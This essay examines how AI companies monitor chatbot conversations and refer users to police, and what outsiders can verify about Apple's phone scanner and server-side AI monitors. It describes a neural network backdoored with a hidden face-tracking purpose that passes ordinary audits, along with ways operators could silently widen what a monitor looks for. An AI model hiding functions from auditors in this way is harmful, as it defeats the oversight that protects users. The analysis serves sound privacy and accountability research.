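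If the talks on 8 December fail, the interim regulation stays in force until 3 April 2028, and Parliament will probably have to vote on the same questions again.

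## From safety filter to police referral: monitoring of AI conversations

American AI companies can already do much of what Europe's negotiators are arguing about. They use classifiers to infer what people mean, and may report a user to the police without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) calls this proactive referral. US law permits it in emergencies but doesn't require it, so each company decides whom to report.

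### From a diary to a felony charge

Early on 26 September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Anthropic's Claude that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office. A day later she wrote that she had got a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) takes this account from news coverage of the arrest report. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK covered it in *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

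Cheon and colleagues follow such a conversation through detection, review, referral and later use, and ask what each step changes. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, according to which people share information under the rules of a particular setting, as a patient does with a doctor. If the information then reaches someone new or is used for a new purpose, that step needs its own justification, even if the previous step was justified.

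Detection differs from answering only in its purpose. Claude processed the woman's messages to answer them, while Anthropic's monitoring software checked the same text for danger and flagged it. No person had read any of it at that point.

Human reviewers then read the flagged material. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, so one flagged sentence can lead them to read far more than that sentence. The extra context helps them recognise a novelist or a bad joke, but it's still only what the user typed. Anthropic's reviewers could hardly check whether the woman really had a gun, just as Google's could not see that a nurse had asked for a father's photographs.

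A referral brings in people who can check the threat, but they may do so by going to the person's home. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested the woman at home. A referral can also include account details and the whole conversation, including parts unrelated to the threat.

Prosecution shifts the purpose of monitoring from preventing harm to punishment. The woman is charged with making written threats, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had told officers that she used Claude like a "diary". Cheon and colleagues point out that some threat laws apply only if another person received the threat or could have seen it, and it isn't obvious that text typed to an AI qualifies. Before the police became involved, the only people known to have read these messages were Anthropic's reviewers. A prosecutor who treated them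 as the audience would be relying on the monitoring to complete the offence.

Cheon and colleagues want to require a judge's approval before anyone uses a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. They model this on the US law that bars prosecutors from using addiction treatment records against a patient without the patient's consent or a court order. Police could still use the conversation in the ordinary way as evidence of other crimes.

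### The account OpenAI did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account used for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting, and two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. The reviewers had considered a police referral as well as a ban, but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for one.

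Cheon and colleagues observe that detection and review both worked, so the outcome depended on the threshold for a referral. OpenAI banned the account about eight months before the attack, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. O'Leary does not describe what the user wrote, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

The ban achieved little. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

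OpenAI has loosened its criteria and may now refer a user who has not discussed a target, a means or a time, if reviewers still see a potential risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. At the ministers' request, OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police. O'Leary writes that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

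She dates the changes to "the past several months", which suggests that OpenAI had at least begun them before the attack. If so, reviewing the accounts it had already banned might have led it to report this one to the police in time. She doesn't mention any such review, and nobody knows what the police would have done with a report.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI reported on 30 October, in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The post doesn't break the number down by country, outcome or type of threat, or give a figure for an earlier quarter, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company's *Trust & transparency* page allows some comparison.

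| What OpenAI counted | Period | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referrals to law enforcement | July–September 2026 | More than 200 |
| Emergency requests from governments | January–June 2026 | 28 |
| Government requests for the content of accounts | January–June 2026 | 146 |
| Government requests for other account data | January–June 2026 | 620 |
| Reports to NCMEC | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

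So OpenAI volunteered more reports to the authorities in three months than it had received government requests for content, including emergency requests, in the previous six. OpenAI's staff alone decide whether to make a referral, but a government requesting data has to meet a formal standard. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires valid legal process or an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

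Two hundred people per quarter is still a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Even with 200 million users, it would be about one in a million. Such a low number is consistent with careful reviewing, but also with missing many dangerous people. If OpenAI's alarms are like those in the earlier example, where fewer than one in 100 was right, its staff may have opened thousands of harmless conversations to find these 200. OpenAI hasn't published how many they opened.

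The public hears about very few of these cases. *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a Tom's Hardware story that describes the Florida conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach police since August.

OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports about two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other involved a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began on about 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported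 him before the quarter whose total the case is supposed to illustrate.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission matters, because a man planning a murder and a man playing along with a story that the chatbot is helping to develop may type similar words. The replies could show which he was doing.

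OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. The company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not committed to counting referrals by country. It could also leave out the most useful figure, the share of referrals that police found groundless.

### What six companies publish about their rules

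Cheon and colleagues checked the public documents of six US companies against eight criteria for a justified referral. They based the criteria on three older settings. Therapists must keep confidences but may break them to prevent serious harm. Companies that host public posts monitor them under their own rules. E-mail providers store private messages and may volunteer them to the government only in a few situations, such as an emergency. A chatbot conversation resembles all three, since people confide in the chatbot, a company stores and monitors what they write, and they don't write it for the public.

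Some criteria are strict requirements. A referral must concern serious harm to life or physical safety, and a person must make the decision using facts from the conversation. The company must publish in advance how it handles such cases and which facts count, and must pass on only what is necessary. Normally the danger should also be imminent and the target identifiable. Cheon and colleagues allow a narrow exception for someone who is clearly preparing an attack but hasn't named a date or a victim. They also recommend sending people at risk of self-harm to crisis services instead of the police, telling users about a referral once the danger has passed, and adopting the separate control over punishment described above.

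They applied these criteria to 27 documents, including privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices.

| Company | Published grounds for disclosing a conversation without a request | States that a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others in its safety notice; also rights and property in its privacy policy | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No |
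| Microsoft | Emergencies, and crimes against the company, its employees or its customers | No |
| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, and protection of rights and property, among others | No |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | No |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property and personal safety | No |

No company disclosed the specific facts it uses to decide on a referral, and none stated whether it tells the user afterwards. Five of the six have policies to notify users when a government asks for their data, but none applies its policy to reports it makes on its own initiative. Users can appeal an OpenAI ban, but they cannot object to a referral they never learn about.

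OpenAI does best in this comparison only if its safety notice overrides its broader privacy policy, and OpenAI has not said publicly which one prevails. The three evaluators at first assumed the privacy policy prevailed. They later agreed to prioritize documents that deal specifically with referrals, which improved the results for OpenAI and Microsoft.

Anthropic seems to have been more careful in the Florida case than its published rules require. Its staff reportedly read the messages before contacting the authorities, although the company doesn't promise human review in its documents. Dellinger attributes the referral to an Anthropic rule about "imminent physical harm or death", but that rule covers responses to government requests. The terms for reports the company makes without a request are broader, since they include serious harm to property and leave the decision to the company's sole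 discretion.

The three evaluators were study authors, and they agreed unanimously on 41 of 48 judgments. They read only public documents, so the companies' internal rules may well be stricter. But people deciding what to tell a chatbot can't see those rules.

### How the companies' position differs from Apple's

AI companies already receive the text of users' conversations, so they don't need new software on anyone's phone to monitor it. They can start reporting a new group of users by giving their reviewers different instructions, and outsiders would hardly notice.

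A company that runs a chatbot takes part in its users' conversations, whereas Apple had no part in making the pictures people stored in iCloud. ChatGPT replies to people who tell it about violence. Families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026).

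That possible responsibility gives a company a better reason to intervene than a phone maker has, but it also gives the company an incentive to report the wrong people. A needless referral does it little harm, while a missed attack can bring a lawsuit, so cautious lawyers will favour reporting. If the chatbot's replies contributed to the problem, the company also has an interest in handing over only the user's half of the conversation. That conflict of interest is why the lawyer's complaint deserves an answer, although there is no evidence that it influenced what OpenAI handed over in Brazil.

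Users can also leave more easily, since changing chatbots takes a few minutes, while avoiding a scanner built into the iPhone would mean buying another phone. Switching among these six companies gains a user little privacy, because all of them reserve broad rights to share information. Users get more privacy by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers, where no company sees the text. People planning violence can do the same, so strict monitoring of commercial chatbots may catch mostly people who are impulsive or careless.

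### A duty to report, or mission creep

Those who want companies to report can point first to the eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI judged an account dangerous enough to ban but told nobody who might have intervened, so the ban removed the threat from its product without making anyone in the town safer. Therapists already have a legal duty to do more. Under *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case, a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Cheon and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior for a similarly narrow duty on AI companies. If a profession that depends on confidentiality accepts this exception, a technology company can hardly claim that its users' privacy rules it out.

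The companies might also go further than therapists. A therapist is trained to assess a patient and usually knows them, whereas a reviewer sees a stranger's text. In California, a therapist's duty to protect applies only to threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. None of the six companies has published such a limit, and OpenAI has said that a user need not mention a target.

Looser criteria refer more harmless people to the police. Suppose that reviewers see 1,000 users a year who write seriously about killing someone, and that ten of them will go on to attack. A strict rule refers 50 users, including four of the ten. A looser rule refers 400, including eight. The looser rule finds four more attackers but also sends police to 346 more people who would never have hurt anyone, or about 87 for each additional attacker. These numbers are invented, but any real threshold involves a similar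 trade-off. Many people would accept 87 polite visits to prevent a murder, but far fewer would accept 87 detentions of 54 days. Whether a looser rule is acceptable therefore depends heavily on what the police do with a referral, which the company doesn't control.

Critics also fear that people will stop confiding in chatbots. The evidence that Cheon and colleagues cite comes mostly from government surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data the US government collected, visits to Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects fell, and so did searches for terms that people thought might attract official attention. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for referrals by AI companies. If it occurred, the loss would be serious, because a chatbot can't calm someone down or suggest help if they hide their violent thoughts, and the monitor can't detect those thoughts either. Similarly,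 patients who fear forced treatment sometimes hide suicidal thoughts from their doctors. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", which can reassure people only while that policy remains in place.

The critics' best point is about how companies make these rules. The EU has argued for more than four years, largely in public, about what companies may search for and who must approve it. Canadian ministers met OpenAI on a Tuesday and had written commitments by Thursday. They had an excellent reason, and OpenAI published the letter. But no parliament voted on the criteria, and a government that regards protest as a threat to public safety could ask for its own direct contact in the same way.

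Reporting a specific and serious threat is not mission creep. OpenAI's reviewers were already considering referrals in June 2025, and few people would expect a company to keep quiet about a user who names a sheriff's office and then mentions a new gun. On the reported facts, the Florida referral looks justified under Cheon and colleagues' criteria, except that Anthropic had not published what would lead to a referral.

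OpenAI's looser threshold now covers people who have described no plan, so reviewers have to predict what they will do. Tumbler Ridge is a good argument for this expansion, and OpenAI announced it openly. It would be easier to defend if OpenAI used milder measures first in doubtful cases. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening.

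The general terms carry the greater risk of mission creep. All six companies' written rules would let them disclose conversations to protect property or their own rights. None of them is publicly known to have referred a chatbot user to the police for either reason, and they may not intend to. As a simple remedy, Cheon and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each broad clause stating that unrequested referrals follow the narrower safety notice. Most of the six companies do not yet have such a notice and would have to write one first.

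## What outsiders could check about a phone scanner

Someone who confides in a chatbot mostly has to take the company's word for how it handles an alarm. In 2021, by contrast, Apple planned checks that would let outsiders confirm how its phone scanner worked, and it claimed that users would not have to trust Apple.

Apple was in effect making five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What Apple offered in support |
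| --- | --- |
| The phone runs the software Apple describes | Security researchers can inspect the code |
| Everyone gets the same software and list | One signed system worldwide, and a published root hash |
| The list came from the bodies Apple names | Statements from the suppliers, and an audit on Apple's campus |
| The list contains only known abuse pictures | Two suppliers under different governments, and human review |
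| Reviewers report only child abuse | Apple's promise |

A scanner can pass some of these checks and fail others. If two child-safety bodies both supplied photographs of a protest, every phone would have the same list and the list would come from the bodies Apple named, but it would still wrongly include the protest photographs.

### The same list on every phone

Apple planned to ship the scanning program, the match threshold and the list inside the operating system, never as a separate download. It distributes the same system to all users, with a digital signature that nobody can produce without Apple's secret key. Apple could still give a chosen person a different list, but only by building and signing a special system for that person's phone, which is the kind of work it refused to do for the FBI in 2016. Its conclusion that it could not do this, even under pressure, is therefore slightly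 too strong.

Apple also planned to publish a root hash for each version of the system, so that people could confirm they had the same list as everyone else. A root hash is a short number calculated from a whole list, and it changes if any entry changes. It is usually calculated with a Merkle tree, which combines the entries in pairs, then combines the results in the same way until one number remains.

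Suppose the scrambled list has four entries: 12, 31, 45 and 60. The rule for combining two numbers is to triple the first, add the second and keep the last two digits. Then 12 and 31 give 67, while 45 and 60 give 95. Combining 67 and 95 gives the root, 96. If somebody changes the 45 to 46, the root becomes 99. An owner whose phone shows 99 knows that her list differs from the published one, but not how it differs.

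This toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing 45 to 44 and 60 to 63 leaves the root at 96. With a real cryptographic hash, nobody knows a practical way to make changes that keep the same root. The tree also lets an operator prove that one entry is on the list without showing the others. To prove it for 45, the operator reveals only 60 and 67, and anyone can redo the sums and get 96. For a list of a million entries, twenty such numbers are enough.

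Levy and Robinson, the British intelligence specialists who defended scanning, suggest a similar scheme in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). They would also tie every search to the published root, so that a search fails if anyone has altered the list.

On Educated Guesswork, Rescorla accepted the general reasoning behind Apple's root hash but doubted that it would give people much assurance in practice. One reason is that the phone itself calculates the hash it displays, so a compromised phone could show the right hash for the wrong list. A researcher would have to examine that phone without relying on its own software. Even reading its storage directly might not be enough, because the storage has its own processor, which somebody could also have altered. Specialised hardware can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Apple's plan did not include such a proof,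 but such hardware may suit AI monitors on a company's servers.

Somebody who can alter one person's phone that thoroughly can probably copy the photographs directly, so this gap matters less than it may seem to.

Rescorla's other objection is more troubling because it doesn't involve tampering with anyone's phone. Apple could put the entries for every country on one worldwide list and decide on its servers which ones apply in each country. For example, it could run the second hash against a different list for each country. Every phone would show the same root, but a picture that led to a review in one country would have no effect in another. Outsiders can't see this from the phone because the code that makes the decision is on Apple's servers.

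### Reading the code, and what it doesn't show

Apple said many of its claims about the phone were "subject to code inspection by security researchers". Researchers could check, for example, that the program compared pictures only with the list, and that it calculated the root from the list on the phone.

Outsiders would have had to work to check the scanner, because most of the iPhone's code is not public and researchers have to reconstruct what it does from the finished program. Rescorla pointed out that Apple had not always welcomed such research, and that it had not published the details of NeuralHash, which anyone checking the scanner would need.

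Ygvar's discovery of NeuralHash in August 2021 shows that outsiders can find a scanner's code without Apple's help, but that it can take months. The code had been on people's phones since December 2020, and Ygvar had a reason to look because Apple had just announced the scanner. A quiet change to a program that nobody was arguing about might go unnoticed for longer.

Inspection also helps attackers. Within hours of Ygvar's publication, someone had produced a collision. Apple's defence against engineered matches was the second hash, which had to stay secret, so outsiders could not inspect it.

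Apple could have eased this problem by letting a few trusted researchers test the second hash under a confidentiality agreement. The public would then have had to trust those researchers, but that is better than no test.

Even with a complete copy of the program, a researcher can't tell everything it can do. A person can follow the instructions in ordinary code, but a neural network's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that developers produce by training it. Apple wrote that NeuralHash contained no features taken from abuse images, such as faces, and had no ability to find them elsewhere. Researchers could confirm which network was running by reading the code, but they could not confirm Apple's claim by reading the numbers.

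### A fingerprint program with a second purpose

Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, tested whether the supplier of a fingerprinting program could hide another function in it. They trained neural networks to recognise copies of listed pictures, as a scanner should, and also the face of one chosen person in photographs not used in training. They did this for ten people and compared the results with those of networks they had trained only to find copies.

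| | Ordinary network | Network with the hidden purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New photographs of the chosen person that it flagged | About 1% | 67% |
| Photographs of other people that it matched by face | About 1% | 0.5% |
| False alarms per million ordinary pictures | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The two kinds of network found copies about equally well. A single network that looked for all ten people at once still flagged 51 percent of their new photographs. The hidden function needed only one extra entry on the reference list. The picture behind that entry could look like ordinary illegal material, so an auditor who viewed every picture on the list would have no reason to object to that one.

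An ordinary test would not reveal the second purpose, because it measures how many copies the scanner finds and how many false alarms it raises, and both figures look normal. Testing the network on a large collection of faces wouldn't help either, because the network would flag almost none of them. Jain and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity for pictures with and without faces and found no noticeable difference. They don't claim that the function is undetectable. An auditor with photographs of the chosen person would see at once that the scanner flagged far too many of them, but would have to know whom to test for.

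The experiment doesn't show that Apple's scanner could have tracked people this way. The networks raised nearly 3,000 times as many false alarms as Apple assumed for NeuralHash. They also counted fingerprints as matching if they were close, while Apple required identical ones. Someone with 45 photographs of the chosen person might reach Apple's threshold of 30 matches, but the second hash would probably reject ordinary portraits, and a reviewer would not report them. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker both supplies the program and receives the flagged pictures.

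Those assumptions fit a government-mandated scanner better than one that a phone company designs for itself. Levy and Robinson dismiss the idea that governments would put their own code into commercial products, writing that no technically competent, responsible government would require it. That may be true of Britain, but the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows notices requiring accredited technology, which an outside supplier could provide. The people accrediting it would presumably test how accurately it finds abuse pictures, and a network with a hidden purpose would score as well on that test as one without.

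### Where the list came from, and what is on it

To show where the list came from, Apple would have asked each child-safety organisation for an attestation, a formal statement identifying the full list it had sent. In a secure room on its campus, Apple would then have proved to an auditor that it had compared the lists and scrambled the result correctly. The organisations could also have carried out the audit themselves.

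If an Apple employee had secretly added an entry, the resulting list wouldn't have matched the attestations, which would have been useful evidence against Apple. Apple also promised an independent auditor in a memo, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). But it gave no date for publishing the root hashes and cancelled the scanner before any of these checks began.

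Rescorla was surprised that the audit had to take place on Apple's campus. Cryptographers can often replace such a visit with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Apple could perhaps have published one. Rescorla also wanted to know which organisation outside the United States would supply the second list. Without its name, nobody could find out whether it had ever been audited.

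Neither the attestations nor the audit on campus would have involved looking at a picture. Apple presented this as an advantage, because the suppliers would not have to hand over anything sensitive. But the auditor could have confirmed only that two organisations had supplied an entry, not that the picture behind it showed child abuse.

Somebody would have to look at the pictures to establish that. Levy and Robinson call for an outside audit of the contents, and write that the legal barriers to one could be overcome "relatively easily". The Concentrix audit of NCMEC's list has since supported that claim, at least in the United States. For a phone scanner, the auditors would also have to calculate the fingerprint of each picture they viewed and check that it was in NCMEC's attestation. Otherwise NCMEC could show them one collection and send Apple the fingerprints of another. They would have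 to repeat the work whenever the list grew, and do the same at the second organisation.

A thorough audit of this kind would miss few ordinary false entries. It would still depend on the auditors' judgment in borderline cases, and it would not catch the altered abuse pictures that Hooda and colleagues used to watch a place. Levy and Robinson acknowledge in a footnote that people would have to trust the charities involved somewhat.

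### The reviewers

Apple's reviewers were the last protection against a bad list, and the part of the system that outsiders would have known least about. Apple wrote that outside auditors could confirm that it had not added other pictures to the list, but it offered no such audit of its promise that reviewers would report only child abuse.

The design limited dishonest reviewers, who could report only accounts that had passed the threshold and had no control over the system that counted the matches. But Apple relied on its technical system to guard against coerced reviewers, and on the reviewers to catch that system's errors. A government that had corrupted both the list and the reviewers would have got past both safeguards.

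Outsiders could test this claim only with access to the reviewers' decisions. An independent panel might recheck a random sample each year, including accounts that the reviewers had cleared, and publish the number of disagreements. That would show private photographs to even more people. NCMEC and the police would see Apple's reports and might notice a reviewer who kept reporting innocent people, but they would not see the cases the reviewers decided not to report.

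### Checks that the public could run

Kulshrestha and Mayer warned against their own prototype scanner in 2021 and later worked on ways to make scanners easier to check. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes three cryptographic methods that could be added to existing designs, including Apple's.

The first method lets anyone confirm that outside groups have approved the list. This is better than a visit to Apple's campus because the public doesn't have to rely on an auditor's report. If a children's charity and a civil liberties group had both approved a list, Apple could not quietly replace it with one they had never seen. The method can't show how carefully either group reviewed the list, and the groups would still need legal permission to view the material.

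Another method is to prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. In the toy version of Apple's protocol, the secret number was 7, so the listed fingerprint 12 became 84. To show that a photograph with fingerprint 18 was not listed, Apple could publish 18 × 7 = 126, together with a proof that it had used the same secret number for the list. Anyone could then look for 126 on their phone and find that it wasn't there. In the real protocol, this would not reveal the secret number or any of the listed fingerprints.

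A newspaper could ask for such a proof about a famous photograph of a protest, and a political party could ask for one about its logo. But the operator could not answer questions about every picture people sent in, because someone with abuse images could use the answers to learn which of them were listed. Apple designed its system to prevent that. People also have to know which picture to ask about. If a government wants to find whoever leaked a document, the public may never have seen that document. And each proof covers only one fingerprint, so a different crop of the same photograph might need its own proof.

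The remaining method ensures that users eventually learn about false matches. Under Apple's plan, a person whose holiday pictures were mistakenly sent to a reviewer might never have found out. A later notice can't restore that person's privacy, but it would let them complain and give the public some evidence of how often the scanner was wrong. If a few hundred people had shown journalists such notices, Apple would have struggled to keep promising an error rate of one in a trillion.

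Scheffler and colleagues describe the methods as practical and efficient, so computing time is probably not the main obstacle. The organisational work is a greater burden, because somebody has to recruit groups that the public trusts, decide which requests for proofs to answer, and deal with the people who receive notices. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it. None of the three methods would show whether a network like the one Jain and colleagues trained was also scanning for a face.

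### What a sound proof can leave out

Apple had strong proofs for its cryptography, but critics objected mainly to things the proofs did not cover. In *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (USENIX Security 2026), Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk treat this as a fault in how cryptographers work. They write that Apple's analysis met the field's usual standards, but outsiders still had to work out for themselves how the system would behave among real people and institutions.

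A standard security proof compares a protocol with an imaginary machine that does exactly what it should. For Apple's scanner, the machine takes a list of fingerprints and a series of photographs, counts the matches and reveals the matching pictures once there are enough. If the proof is correct, the real protocol is as safe as the machine. But the machine accepts any list. Bellare's *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System* starts from a set of fingerprints that come "from a database of CSAM photos". That is a reasonable assumption for a proof about cryptography, but critics worried most that it might not hold.

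Canetti and colleagues propose that cryptographers also describe what surrounds the machine, in two layers. The first is ordinary software that no proof covers, such as the program that passes NCMEC's list to Apple's servers. The second consists of human decisions with no formally correct answer, such as which pictures NCMEC lists. The cryptographers would then trace every input back to its source and ask what would happen if each program or person behaved differently.

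This exercise changes the promise a company can honestly make from "the system reveals only child abuse images to Apple" to "the system reveals only images that NCMEC has classed as child abuse". The second version makes clear that a person at NCMEC decides what the system finds. The exercise also shows that nothing in the cryptography stops Apple's software from using a list that NCMEC never supplied. Apple suggested an audit to address this, but Canetti and colleagues note that Apple never specified the details.

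Canetti and colleagues' model is a little unfair to Apple because it treats NCMEC as the only supplier of the list and leaves out the comparison with a second organisation's list. Apple also published a threat model about a week after announcing the scanner, which discussed coercion, mistaken entries and dishonest reviewers. Canetti and colleagues suspect that an earlier analysis of this kind might have changed both the system and the public's reaction. That is possible, but many critics objected to any scanning on the device, and better documentation would not have satisfied them.

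The best argument for their method is that it revealed a problem that, as far as they know, nobody had publicly discussed in years of debate about the scanner. To save space, Apple stores photographs using convergent encryption, which derives the key from the file itself. When two people store identical files, the encrypted data is also identical, so Apple can keep one copy for both.

Suppose 500 accounts contain identical copies of one listed picture, and one of those accounts passes the threshold of thirty. Apple can open that account's matching vouchers and see which stored file each belongs to. It can then find the other 499 accounts with the same file, including those with only one match. Apple had promised to learn nothing about matches in accounts below the threshold. Combining the scanner with this storage method broke that promise, even though the scanner's proof was sound and the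 storage method worked as intended.

Most people exposed this way would be storing an actual abuse image, but a harmless picture that matched by mistake could expose everyone who had saved the same file. Canetti and colleagues think US law might have required Apple to report the people it identified. The problem would have mattered less in 2021 than they imply, because they describe the photographs as end-to-end encrypted when Apple still held keys that could open them.

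The method treats NeuralHash as a black box about which nothing can be proved, so it can't show how often images of different faces produce the same hash. It also can't guarantee that its users have thought of every threat.

### Whether partial checks are worth having

Rescorla thinks calling the scanner independently verifiable is a kind of category error. An iPhone is a closed system whose owner already trusts Apple with everything on it, so Rescorla doubts that making one component verifiable achieves much.

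The checks would make it harder to pressure Apple in secret, because more people would have to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. Suppose a government secretly orders the company to look for a photograph of a banned demonstration. Without checks, a few Apple employees could add the photograph's fingerprint, and nobody outside would know. With attestations, a published root hash and a competent auditor, Apple would have to involve two child-safety organisations or deceive the auditor. If outside groups also had to approve the list, the government would need to win them over as well.

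These checks would also give Apple a better answer if the government demanded a change to its list. A company that can change its list in secret can refuse only by saying that it doesn't want to. If the change would show up in a public record, the company can truthfully say that it has no way to comply in secret. This would restore part of the argument that Apple used against the FBI in 2016.

The checks don't protect against a parliament that openly votes to widen the list, and they offer almost no protection against a fingerprinting program with a hidden purpose. They could do some harm if people believed that verifying the list verified the whole scanner. Apple encouraged that belief by saying that users need not trust any single organisation, although its own reviewers would have decided which users to report.

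The full version of *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* includes a redesign of Apple's protocol that aims for stronger guarantees. Any member of the public could verify that the system was searching for the same fingerprints on every phone. Apple could not search for fingerprints that NCMEC had not supplied, and nobody could falsely claim that a user had stored a listed picture. The three researchers call the redesign a thought exercise, and they could not agree on whether deploying such a system would be ethical.

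## What outsiders can check about an AI safety monitor

Outsiders could have examined Apple's scanner because a copy would have been on every iPhone. An AI company keeps its monitors on its own servers, so users can't take them apart the way Ygvar took apart NeuralHash. Someone whose question to a chatbot sets off an alarm often won't know it did.

A monitor is also easier to change than an iPhone's operating system. Its behaviour depends on a classifier's weights (the numbers that training produces) and often on written instructions about what to flag. An employee could change "planning a riot" to "planning a protest" in those instructions in a few seconds, without sending an update to any user's device.

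The five claims Apple had to support for its scanner also apply to a monitor on a server, but users can check very little of each one.

| Claim about the monitor | What a user can check now | What would be better evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It runs the program the company describes | Nothing | Proof from the hardware, or an outsider who reads the code |
| It treats everyone alike | Refusals, by comparing notes with other users, but no silent flags | A record of which version checked which conversation |
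| Its criteria come from the bodies the company names | The company's announcements | A signed statement from each body |
| It looks only for the stated dangers | The published policy | An outsider who reads the criteria and tests the classifier |
| Reviewers act only on those dangers | The company's totals, if it publishes any | An outside check of a sample of decisions |

AI companies don't promise to monitor all customers the same way. Anthropic, for example, lets some approved users work without certain classifiers. A more useful promise would be to monitor each customer in the way the company has described to them.

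### Proving which program is running

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. It encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. When it starts, it hashes the code and settings it has loaded to produce a "measurement". *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how someone elsewhere can then check the program through remote attestation.

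Suppose a customer picks a random number, 4817, and sends it to the processor. The processor returns a report containing 4817 and the measurement, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks that the signature is genuine, that the measurement belongs to the program she expects, and that the number is 4817. Without the number, the company could resend a report it had saved before it changed the program.

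An outsider also has to know which program the measurement identifies. If the program is open source, she can have someone read it and calculate the measurement independently. If it is secret, the report shows only whether the program has changed since the last report.

### Monitoring only what both sides have signed

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses this hardware to limit what an AI company can look for. The company and its customer sign a Plan that sets the scope of the monitoring. An open-source classifier carries out the Plan inside a trusted execution environment.

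The main use is for businesses whose contracts forbid the AI company to keep their data. Such a contract makes monitoring difficult, and Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models in June 2026. Suppose a law firm uses a chatbot to prepare a merger under a contract of this kind. The protocol might work like this:

1. The firm and the AI company agree on two questions, whether a conversation seeks help with a biological weapon and whether it seeks help with breaking into a network. They also agree that the company will receive only a yes or no to each. Both sign the Plan.
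2. The firm uses remote attestation to confirm that the sealed environment contains the agreed classifier and a program that enforces the Plan.
3. The classifier reads each conversation inside the environment, and the company receives the two answers without the text.
4. The company later wants to ask whether the firm is thinking of switching to a rival chatbot. The program rejects the question without running the classifier, because the firm hasn't signed it.

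The company can still widen the monitoring, but it has to ask the customer first. With Apple's scanner, phone owners had no say in what went on the list.

Having to ask customers for consent also has drawbacks. If criminals start misusing the model in a new way, the company needs signatures from thousands of customers before it can look for that misuse, and the customers with the most to hide are the least likely to sign. The company would probably reserve the right to stop serving anyone who refused. Someone with a free account, unlike a large bank, could not bargain over that term.

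### What the signatures leave unproved

The signatures fix the wording of a question but not how the classifier interprets it. If the Plan's question is whether a conversation "presents a security risk", an oversensitive classifier might flag half of the law firm's work without anyone breaking the agreement. If the classifier is open, the firm can test it on old files first and count the false alarms. But ordinary tests can miss a hidden purpose, as they did with Jain and colleagues' fingerprinting network.

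The AI company also can't tell from a "yes" whether the alarm is right. Somebody has to read the conversation to find out, so the Plan must specify who. The hardware can't check that person's judgment.

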